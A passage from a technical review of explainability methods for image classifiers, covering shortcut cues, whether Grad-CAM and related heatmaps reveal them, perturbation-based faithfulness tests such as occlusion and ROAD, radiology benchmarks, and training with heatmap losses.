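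The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The preprint claims to present the first evidence that the problem is widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every anomaly detector it examined relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases.

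### Can people find a cue they don't know about?

In most of these examples, the researchers suspected a problem or knew the data well. An engineer who receives a finished network may neither suspect a problem nor know the data well. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation.

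They trained networks for three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of hands, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising dog breeds. To create a known fault, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a cue to the training images of one class only. They then took images that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to the chosen class. They classed a network as biased if more than 85% switched and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

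They tested four kinds of heatmap, all of which use pixel-level gradients, but did not test class activation maps. They compared pairs of heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the averages for the hospital tag in the bone age task.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
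|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network on a tagged image, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Biased network with normal network, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps mark the tag when a biased network relies on it. But the values in the second row are almost as high, so a viewer could easily conclude that a normal network relies on a tag it ignores. For dog breeds, the normal network's plain gradient map was even more similar to the ideal map of the tag (0.76) than the biased network's was (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from the large dark areas that such maps share.

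The third row covers an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. With Guided Backprop, the two networks' maps look almost the same. The other methods produce different maps, but a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag, and two separately trained networks can differ for many harmless reasons. A fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so an engineer using those would have had a better chance of seeing it, but five chosen at random would all lack it with a probability of $0.8^5$, or 33%.

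For the blurred background, none of the four methods worked reliably even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants learned in advance which cues might be present. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median answers for the biased classifier.

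| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the only group that rejected the biased classifier had both TCAV and a warning about the cues. TCAV needs such a warning to work well because the user has to choose which concept to test.

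*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the cue is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may be able to detect it. Neither paper establishes whether class activation maps can. Their coarse blobs would probably show a tag in a corner at least as plainly as a pixel map does, but they have no obvious advantage for a blurred background or an image without the cue.

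### Maps that look right

People also judge a heatmap by what they expect to see, as Domeniconi and colleagues illustrate using the X-rays with the cross. A map that highlights the cross is correct because the network relies on the cross, but a user who expects heat on the tumour may call it a bad map. The user might then switch to another heatmap method and leave the network as it is. The same user would not doubt an incorrect map that highlighted the tumour.

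Published papers often treat a heatmap that highlights a plausible region as a success. For example, *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* shows Grad-CAM maps of three CT slices, with captions stating that the model "is paying attention to relevant locations of the image". The maps may well be accurate, but three slices cannot rule out that the model relies on a cue in the sharpness of the scans or in some detail inside the lungs. The dental studies that Al-Hammad and colleagues reviewed also usually check heatmaps this way.

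A heatmap can highlight the right area even when the dataset is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify the X-ray. LRP maps were bright in areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19, but the experiments still revealed a bias in the data. A review a year into the pandemic had found no COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use, and in 2025 *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcuts such as patient positioning and text as a major reason. It recommends checking the data for these shortcuts before training, which does not depend on anyone spotting them in a heatmap.

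The same expectation can influence which heatmap method people choose. The online workers in Draelos and Carin's comparison found Grad-CAM more focused on the object than HiResCAM. A developer who has the same impression may choose Grad-CAM for that reason, but that method makes reliance on context harder to see.

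## Tests that separate a misplaced heatmap from a classifier that relies on context

Covering part of an image and running the network again can show whether a suspicious heatmap comes from a fault in the map or in the network. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a train, and the heatmap is bright on the rails. If covering the rails lowers the probability to 0.30 and covering the train lowers it only to 0.85, the map is right and the network relies on context. If the two results are swapped, the network relies on the train and the map is misplaced.

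### When the results are mixed

Often both probabilities fall, or neither does. Covering both regions at once helps to interpret such cases. If $f$ is the probability of "train", the interaction between the two regions is

$$I = f(\text{all visible}) - f(\text{rails hidden}) - f(\text{train hidden}) + f(\text{both hidden}).$$

It is zero when the two effects simply add up. The table gives five invented outcomes, each starting from 0.90.

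| Rails hidden | Train hidden | Both hidden | Interaction | What the network needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0 | Mostly the rails |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | Mostly the train |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | Both together |
| 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.05 | −0.79 | Either one |
| 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0 | Something else |

If either region alone is enough, covering one at a time changes almost nothing, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that the network uses neither. A network that needs both regions will miss a new carriage on a factory floor, while a network that needs only one will recognise the carriage but also report a train on an empty track. For both networks, a heatmap that is bright only on the rails is incomplete rather than misplaced. In the last row, the evidence could be in the overhead wires or in a property of the whole photograph, such as its sharpness.

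Bau (2024), in the course notes *Salience Maps*, points out that a part of the input may matter only in combination with others. Shapley values, a method from game theory, account for this by averaging a region's effect over every combination of the other regions. With two regions, the value for the rails is the mean of their effect when the train is visible and their effect when it is hidden. This gives 0.40 for the rails and 0.45 for the train in the network that needs both regions, and 0.415 and 0.435 in the network that needs either one. The two networks behave very differently but have nearly the same Shapley values, so the four probabilities are more informative than the averages. A grid of 49 cells has $2^{49}$ combinations, about 560 trillion, so a complete test is practical only for a few regions chosen in advance.

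A small drop in probability can also mean a large drop in the odds. If covering the rails lowers the probability of a train from 0.999 to 0.99, the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1. The probability may also fall because another class's score rose. Recording the class score as well avoids both problems, and this score is what a class activation map explains.

### Finding the cause of a misplaced map

If covering the rails barely changes the class score and the map still highlights them, it can help to set the last layer's cells over the rails to zero while leaving the photograph intact. If the score then falls sharply, those cells contributed to it, so they probably hold information from the train. If the score barely changes, the cells contributed little, and the fault is in how the method weighted the channels. Grad-CAM had this fault when it highlighted the part of the image that the masked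 VGG-16 could not use.

Setting a block of feature-map cells to zero is an unnecessary test for a network that averages each feature map and then applies a single weighted sum, because the heatmap already gives each cell's exact contribution to the class score. If such a network produces a misplaced heatmap, the error must come from the features, apart from small errors introduced by enlarging the heatmap. In other networks the test result is less certain, because later layers may respond oddly to a block of zeros.

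### Occlusion

The train example requires knowing which regions to cover. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in the early 2010s, avoids this by testing the whole image. As Bau describes it, the procedure covers part of the image with a small grey square, runs the network, records how far the class score falls, and moves the square to the next position. Plotting each drop at the square's position gives a heatmap. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, the score for "Pomeranian" depended strongly on the dog's face.

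Occlusion changes the pixels directly, so it doesn't depend on whether a deep cell describes the patch beneath it. But it is slower than Grad-CAM, which needs only one forward and one backward pass. Moving a 32-pixel square 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image gives 25 positions in each direction, so the network has to run 625 times.

The size and shape of the cover are also arbitrary. A small square hides only a short stretch of rail, and the network may still make the same prediction from the rest. RISE covers many random parts of the image at once and averages the results, so it can detect some of these cases. It is even slower; *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* reports that it needs thousands of runs for a single microscope slide.

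### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion tests, which Englebert and colleagues used to compare layers, check how a finished heatmap ranks the pixels by removing or adding the hottest ones first. The score is the area under the curve of the classifier's probability for the class as pixels change. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Suppose a network relies on the train, and one heatmap is bright on the train while another is bright on the rails. If we delete a quarter of the pixels at a time, brightest first, the class probability goes from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 with the first map, and from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 with the second. With straight lines joining the points, the areas under the curves are 0.27 and 0.43. A smaller area is better, so the test correctly ranks the first map higher.

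The area measures only the map's faithfulness, so diagnosing the network also requires looking at where the heat is. A small deletion area with heat on the rails suggests that the network relies on context, while a large area suggests that the map has missed the evidence.

The threshold for too large an area under the deletion curve depends on the network, because some networks lose confidence whenever any pixels are missing, which gives every map a small area. Deleting pixels in random order on the same network provides a baseline for comparison, but it leaves many scattered holes, which may damage textures more than one large hole does.

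### ROAD

The outcome also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) examines ROAR (remove and retrain), an earlier procedure that fills the gaps with a fixed colour and trains a new network on the altered images. The paper reports that the gaps themselves can reveal the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map removes pixels on the object's side. The new network can then work out the answer from the position of the gap, so accuracy doesn't fall and the map looks bad.

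Rong and colleagues tested how much information the gaps carry by training a ResNet-18 on masks made from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each mask showed only which pixels an explanation method had selected in an image, not their values. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the gaps in a way that is harder to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise:

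$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}\right) + \tfrac{1}{12}\left(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}\right).$$

If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal neighbours all have 0.3, the missing pixel gets $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$. When some neighbours are missing too, a computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

ROAD removes pixels in two orders, once from the most relevant to the least and once the other way round. For a faithful map, removing the most relevant pixels should lower the probability quickly, and removing the least relevant should hardly matter. Domeniconi and colleagues turn this into a score for a single image:

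$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \left( f(X_k^{\text{least}}) - f(X_k^{\text{most}}) \right),$$

where $X_k^{\text{least}}$ and $X_k^{\text{most}}$ are the image without a share $k$ of its least or most relevant pixels. They use shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If removing the least relevant pixels gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, and removing the most relevant gives 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the four differences average 0.595.

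The new filling made the results much more consistent. When Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods using a fixed colour in the gaps and retraining, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

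None of the eight methods was a class activation map. The hottest pixels of such a map usually form a large blob, and filling a blob from its edges produces a smooth patch that may be just as unlike the network's training images as a grey one. Rong and colleagues showed that a second network had trouble telling filled pixels from original ones, but they scattered the filled pixels at random. ROAD may therefore work less well for class activation maps than it did in their tests.

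### Swapping backgrounds

Changing the background tests the network without using a heatmap. The comparison that Xiao and colleagues made for whole networks also works for a single photograph. A researcher would paste the train once onto the background of another train photograph and once onto a road. If the network gives "train" a probability of 0.80 for the first picture and 0.35 for the second, most of the 0.45 difference comes from the background.

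Repeating the swap on many images also tests the heatmaps. If the maps are accurate, images with more heat on the background should generally show a larger fall in probability after the swap. If the two are unrelated, the maps are a poor guide to this network's use of context. The comparison needs an outline of the object in every image. It also treats the whole background as one cue, so finding out whether the rails or the overhead wires matter would require changing them separately.

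### Images unlike the training data

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a network's response to an altered image shows how it processed the original. But a large grey rectangle in the middle of a scene also makes the image unlike the ordinary photographs the network was trained on, so the score may fall because the evidence is gone or because the image is unusual.

Covering another part of the image helps separate these explanations. Suppose covering the rails lowers the probability of "train" from 0.90 to 0.30. If covering an equally large piece of sky lowers it to 0.35, most of the drop may be unrelated to the rails. If covering the sky lowers it only to 0.88, the rails are a much better explanation. DeGrave and colleagues used 1,000 swaps of random patches as this kind of control.

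More realistic replacements reduce the problem. For microscope slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends blurring a region, filling it with neighbouring tissue or varying its colours, and warns against black or solid patches. But a realistic replacement can also restore the evidence it was meant to remove, which is why Xiao and colleagues avoided image generators. Blurring can leave some of the evidence in place, since blurred rails may still look like rails.

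Every replacement has some of these problems, but the side effects differ, so a result that holds with a grey patch, a blur and a different background is much stronger than one that appears with only one of them.

### Why Grad-CAM passes the randomisation check

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward, and compared the heatmaps after each step. If a heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

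Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in every layer of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random values. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Grad-CAM's maps did change, so it passed this check. It also passed a second one, in which its maps became more disconnected when the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

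Grad-CAM's result was less clear by one measure, structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps scored close to those of the two methods that failed.

A class activation map passes the first step of this check almost automatically. In the original duck example, the class weights were 1 and 0.5, and the two bright cells in the heatmap had the values 4 and 1. Random weights of −0.3 and 0.8 change those values to −1.2 and 1.6, so the peak moves to the opposite corner. The feature maps stay the same, so the comparison can't show whether they describe the right parts of the photograph. Heatmaps mirrored from left to right would put the evidence in the wrong place but still pass, because they change with the weights just as much as the originals.

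Passing the checks therefore shows only that a map depends on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues offer them as a way to rule methods out. Even failing may not be conclusive, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. In its experiments, networks learned from images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed the checks on these tasks and highlighted the right object.

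### Trivial maps that score well

Some faithfulness measures give high scores to maps that contain no information about the network. Domeniconi and colleagues showed this with three trivial maps, using 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. The first map had random values, the second was 1 everywhere except for one pixel at 0, and the third was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1.

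The third map did well on Average Drop, a widely used measure. Average Drop multiplies the image $X$ by the map $M$, pixel by pixel, and calculates how much of the probability is lost:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; f(X) - f(X \odot M)\right)}{f(X)}.$$

Domeniconi and colleagues put $f(X \odot M)$ in the denominator, but this is probably a mistake, because the loss could then exceed 100%. Multiplying every pixel by 0.5 darkens the photograph but hides nothing. A network will usually still recognise the object, so the loss is close to zero, the best possible score.

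ADCC, a composite measure from 2021, was supposed to prevent this by including two more properties. Complexity, $C$, is the average value of the map, so it is low for a compact one. Coherency, $H$, is the correlation between the map and a new map made from the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3 \left( \frac{1}{H} + \frac{1}{1 - C} + \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{AD}} \right)^{-1}.$$

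The map of 0.5s has a complexity of 0.5. If the method returns the same map for the darkened image, the coherency is 1, and with an Average Drop of 0.05 the ADCC is 0.74. A compact map with a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.2 and an Average Drop of 0.3 would score only slightly higher, at 0.79. In the experiment, the map of 0.5s matched real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

ROAD detected all three trivial maps. When nearly all pixels have the same value, their order is arbitrary, so removing the "most relevant" ones does about as much damage as removing the "least relevant". Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD and named the new measure ARCC:

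$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3 \left( \frac{1}{H} + \frac{1}{1 - C} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}} \right)^{-1}.$$

With a ROAD score of 0.02, the map of 0.5s would fall from 0.74 to 0.06.

ROAD used alone has a different weakness, because it uses only the ranking of the pixels by heatmap value. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which turns a faint 0.1 into a bright 0.75. The heat appeared to cover far more of the image, but ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

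### Shapes on "Where's Waldo?" backgrounds

To check whether ARCC prefers accurate maps, Domeniconi and colleagues drew filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books. They randomised the shapes' colours, sizes, angles and positions. All six classes used the same range of backgrounds, and the test scenes did not appear in training, so the background carried no information about the class. The networks must therefore have relied on the shapes to reach about 99% accuracy.

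They then made maps with ten methods, five of them based on class activations, and measured how closely each map matched the shape's pixels. ARCC had the highest correlation with this match. On FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good. Average Drop had the lowest correlation of all the measures.

Many of the shapes were very small, which may favour ARCC because it rewards compact maps. Suppose two maps both have a coherency of 0.9 and a ROAD score of 0.6, but one has a complexity of 0.2 and the other 0.7. Their ARCC scores are 0.74 and 0.49. If the network relies on a wide stretch of water, the second map could be the accurate one. Domeniconi and colleagues also took the class activation maps from the end of the shallowest stage, so the correlations don't show how well ARCC ranks maps from the last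 layer.

High accuracy also does not prove that a network used the whole shape. One corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle. If the network used only that corner, a map marking only the corner would be correct but would overlap poorly with the whole triangle.

A network trained on these images has no context to rely on, so the dataset is useful for detecting misplaced maps but not for testing how well a map exposes a misleading background. The features of simple shapes may also keep their location in deep layers more reliably than those of a bird among leaves. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes. A good result on the shapes is a reason to try a method on photographs, but it doesn't show that the method's maps are accurate for a network trained on ImageNet.

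### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

For natural images and medical scans, researchers usually compare heatmaps with regions that people have marked. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) did this for seven methods and ten findings in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to give a human score for comparison.

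They used two measures. Intersection over union divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The hit rate is a less strict measure than IoU. It measures how often the heatmap's hottest pixel lies inside the reference outline. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the heatmap's outline had an IoU of only 0.078 with the reference, but its hottest pixel was a hit.

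Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but its average IoU was 26.6% below the radiologists' and its average hit rate was 29.4% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. For two of the ten findings, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists. The journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), reports that the gap was largest for small findings and complex shapes.

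A low score can be hard to interpret, as the results for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers show. The network recognised these devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest pixel was on a device in only 35.7% of cases. The network may have relied on something that accompanies the devices. It may equally have relied on the devices themselves while the map put the heat elsewhere, or the grid may have been too coarse for a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the heatmap method is responsible. Covering the tubes and running the network again could test this directly.

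A high hit rate is ambiguous too. An enlarged heart fills much of the middle of an X-ray, so heat in the centre will often count as a hit whatever the network relies on. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a hit rate of 96.4% for enlarged hearts on NIH images. The same network's hit rate for thickening of the lung's lining was 5.3% on Vietnamese images.

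They mainly wanted to know whether heatmaps could reveal wrong diagnoses. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH images and tested them on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. For each map, they divided the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, the ratio is 1.6.

For positive diagnoses at NIH, this ratio separated the DenseNet's correct answers from its mistakes no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.484. The distance of the class score from the decision threshold had an AUC of 0.646. In Hanoi the ratio's AUC was higher, at 0.618, but still below the 0.685 for distance from the threshold. Adding the ratio to a detector based on the model's confidence and calibrated at NIH never improved the AUC by more than 0.011. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the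 randomisation check.

This does not prove that the maps were misplaced, because a false alarm can come from a harmless shadow in the lung, and an accurate map would then highlight the lung. Chapagai and colleagues add that for a network with global average pooling, the class activation map only rearranges the class score, so it is not independent evidence about the diagnosis.

### What to report with a heatmap

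The recent review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* calls for a perturbation test before anyone claims that a highlighted region drives a prediction. *AgroVisNet*, for example, states in its abstract that Grad-CAM evidence indicates that the model relies on diseased parts of leaves rather than the background. By the review's standard, supporting that claim would require measuring how the score changes after altering the diseased parts.

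The review also recommends reporting results from at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method and describing where they disagree. For high-risk medical uses, it proposes that regulators require several methods and testing at more than one hospital. Eshghi and colleagues limit their comparisons to results from shared or clearly labelled test procedures, so a useful report also names the layer, the threshold and what replaced the hidden pixels.

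The pathology review lists ROAR among the suitable measures of faithfulness, but Rong and colleagues had already shown that the shape of the removed region can distort ROAR's results. ROAD is probably the better choice, and it needs far less computation.

Agreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion is good evidence that the heatmap marks the region the network uses, because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. But that region may be context rather than the object. If a network recognises trains by their rails, both methods should highlight the rails, so a report also needs to include the share of heat that falls on the object and the change in the score when the object is hidden.

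## Training a network to attend to the object

If tests show that a network relies on context, its developers can retrain it. One way is to add a term to the loss that penalizes heat in unwanted parts of the class activation map, which is possible because the map is computed from the network's own values. This reliably changes the map, but it may not change the evidence behind the class score.

### Skateboards without people

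*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) tried this on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes with labels for everything in each image. Some objects rarely appear without another. For example, skis appear with a person in about 2,200 training images and without one in only 29.

To find the worst cases, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and compared its average probability $\hat{p}(b)$ for an object $b$ in images with and without another class $z$:

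$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{mean of } \hat{p}(b) \text{ where } b \text{ and } z \text{ both appear}}{\text{mean of } \hat{p}(b) \text{ where } b \text{ appears without } z}.$$

The ratio was 2.08 for microwaves with ovens and 7.36 for skateboards with people. They selected 20 such pairs of an object $b$ and its companion $c$, then trained the network further with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 L_O + \lambda_2 L_R, \qquad L_O = \sum_{x,y} M_b(x,y)\, M_c(x,y),$$

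where $M_b$ and $M_c$ are the two class activation maps and $L_O$ is added up over the images that show both classes. Suppose the skateboard map has 4 over the rider and 1 over the board, while the person map has 5 over the rider and 0 over the board. The overlap is $4 \times 5 + 1 \times 0 = 20$. Moving the 4 from the rider to the board lowers it to 0.

Moving the 4 to the empty sky would also lower it to 0. Singh and colleagues foresaw this and added a grounding term, which keeps both maps close to the maps $M^{\text{pre}}$ of the ordinary network:

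$$L_R = \sum_{x,y} \left( |M_b^{\text{pre}} - M_b| + |M_c^{\text{pre}} - M_c| \right).$$

The two terms partly conflict. If the ordinary network's skateboard map was bright on the rider, the grounding term pulls the heat back there.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the experiments with their own code. The table gives both sets of results as mean average precision over the 20 objects, which is high when images containing the object get higher scores than images without it. The last three rows show alternatives that don't use heatmaps.

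| Training | Without companion, original | Without companion, repeated | With companion, original | With companion, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Heatmap loss | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Split channels | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Extra weight for images without the companion | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Images with both classes removed | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |

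The large gap between the results with and without the companion is partly due to how rarely the object appears without it. The test set has 984 images of skis with a person, 9 of skis alone and 39,511 without skis. Suppose a network detects every pair of skis and also reports skis in one of every thousand images without them, or about 40 images. When the 984 images are tested together with those without skis, 96% of its detections are correct, but when the 9 images are used instead, only 18% are, although the network recognises skis equally well in both cases. Comparisons between training methods within a column don't have this problem.

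The heatmap loss raised precision slightly when the companion was missing and lowered it slightly when the companion was present. In the original experiments, precision without the companion rose for 18 of the 20 objects, including from 14.8 to 22.6 for skateboards. For spoons shown with bowls, it fell from 42.7 to 35.9. Singh and colleagues suggest that the area around the companion also contains useful information, which the loss discourages the network from using.

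They also tested the networks on UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual situations. On the three classes that the two collections share, the heatmap loss raised the score from 42.0 to 45.3, and from 43.0 to 46.8 in the repeated experiment. These gains suggest that the loss reduced reliance on context somewhat.

### How the heat can move while the evidence stays

A network can satisfy a heatmap loss and still rely on the same context cue. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the mechanism, which doesn't show how often training produces such a network.

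The simplest case needs no change to the features at all. In the original duck example, let the duck be in the top left cell and the water in the bottom right. Channel 2 detects the water, with a weight of 0.5 for "duck" and 0 for "goose", and accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. Now suppose a heatmap loss penalises the duck map's value of 1 over the water. Training can subtract 0.5 from channel 2's weight for both classes:

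| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 2's weight for duck and goose | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and −0.5 |
| Duck map over the water | 1 | 0 |
| Scores of duck and goose | 1.25 and 1 | 1 and 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The difference between the duck and goose scores stays the same for every image, and so do the probabilities. The network still uses the water to choose between duck and goose, but the water now lowers the goose score, and the duck map is dark over the water.

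This shortcut doesn't work for the COCO-Stuff networks, which compute a separate probability for each class. Features can still move, however. As an earlier section explained, the class score depends only on the mean of each feature map. Suppose the loss adds a penalty $\lambda M_t(x,y)$ for the heat of the correct class $t$ at every cell outside the object. The derivative of the loss with respect to channel $k$ is then

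$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k(x,y)} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_c (P_c - y_c)\, w_k^c + \begin{cases} \lambda w_k^t & \text{outside the object} \\ 0 & \text{on the object.} \end{cases}$$

For a channel that supports the correct class, the extra term lowers the values over the water, and the network can recover the lost score by raising the channel's values over the duck. Neither the extra term nor the classification loss specifies which pixels should produce those higher values. In the last grid of ResNet-50, every cell's receptive field covers the whole image, so a cell over the duck can respond to the water beside it. Unlike ordinary training, a heatmap loss favours shifting the response to water into the cells over the duck.

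The network would need some way to find the duck to put the heat there. It could detect anything that stands out from the background, or favour the middle of the picture. Neither method requires telling a duck from a goose. But the mathematics also allows a network that can already find the duck to learn to use the duck's features instead.

The repeated experiment is the most direct evidence. With the published setting of $\lambda_2 = 0.01$, Kim and colleagues' maps drifted far from the objects, and precision without the companion was 24.6, hardly better than the ordinary network's 23.9. Without the grounding term, it was 24.4. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 stopped the drift and gave the 26.9 in the table. Here, moving the maps easily reduced the overlap but brought almost no benefit. The result does not show which pixels supplied the heat after it moved. Covering the person in the same photographs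 before and after training would test that.

Heo and colleagues deliberately moved heatmaps in 2019, and their results also support the argument. They show that training can produce such solutions when researchers look for them, but not that a loss intended to improve the evidence usually produces them.

### Heatmaps that follow the image

Another kind of heatmap loss requires the map to change with the image, without specifying where the heat should be. With Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), a 2022 method, mirroring a scan should also mirror its heatmap. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested CGC on brain tumours in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

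Let $g(x)$ be the Grad-CAM map of image $x$, and let $T_i$ be a random crop and flip applied to image $i$. The loss for that image is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}\left(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i))\right)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}\left(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j))\right)/\tau\right)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.5, and the sum runs over all images in the batch. The numerator compares the transformed map with the map of the transformed image. The denominator also includes maps of other images, which prevents the network from giving every image the same map. With one other image and similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.22. If all the maps were identical, it would be 0.69.

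The formula contains nothing about tumours, so a network that relied on a mark at the edge of the scan could satisfy the formula by highlighting the mark wherever the crop and flip put it.

The dataset contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. *An automated deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI imagery* reports that the slices came from two institutions in Guangzhou and Tianjin between 2005 and 2010, and that 1,426 show gliomas, 930 pituitary tumours and 708 meningiomas. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish the three types, with and without CGC. They divided the data into five parts, keeping each patient's slices together, and tested on each part in turn.

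| Measure | Better if | Ordinary | CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | Higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Hottest point inside the tumour (pointing game) | Higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | Higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localisation improved clearly, but the results on the three measures of faithfulness were mixed. CGC did better on insertion, worse on deletion and the same on IROF (iterative removal of features), which removes whole regions of the image in order of their average heat. The results for individual tumour types were also inconsistent. For meningiomas, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 while IROF rose from 0.44 to 0.53. For gliomas, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92 while IROF fell from 0.42 to 0.39.

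Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure and report localisation and faithfulness separately. Their results support this but don't show that CGC made the maps less faithful, since the study used one network, one dataset and one random seed. The paper also includes no numerical measure of whether the maps followed the flips and crops, which the loss directly trains them to do.

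Even with CGC, 82% of the heat was outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, the network was right 94% of the time, but the hottest point was inside the tumour in only 12.67% of slices. The coarse grid may explain some of this, because the network reduces a scan 384 pixels wide to a final grid of 12 by 12 cells. The network may also have relied on something other than the tumour.

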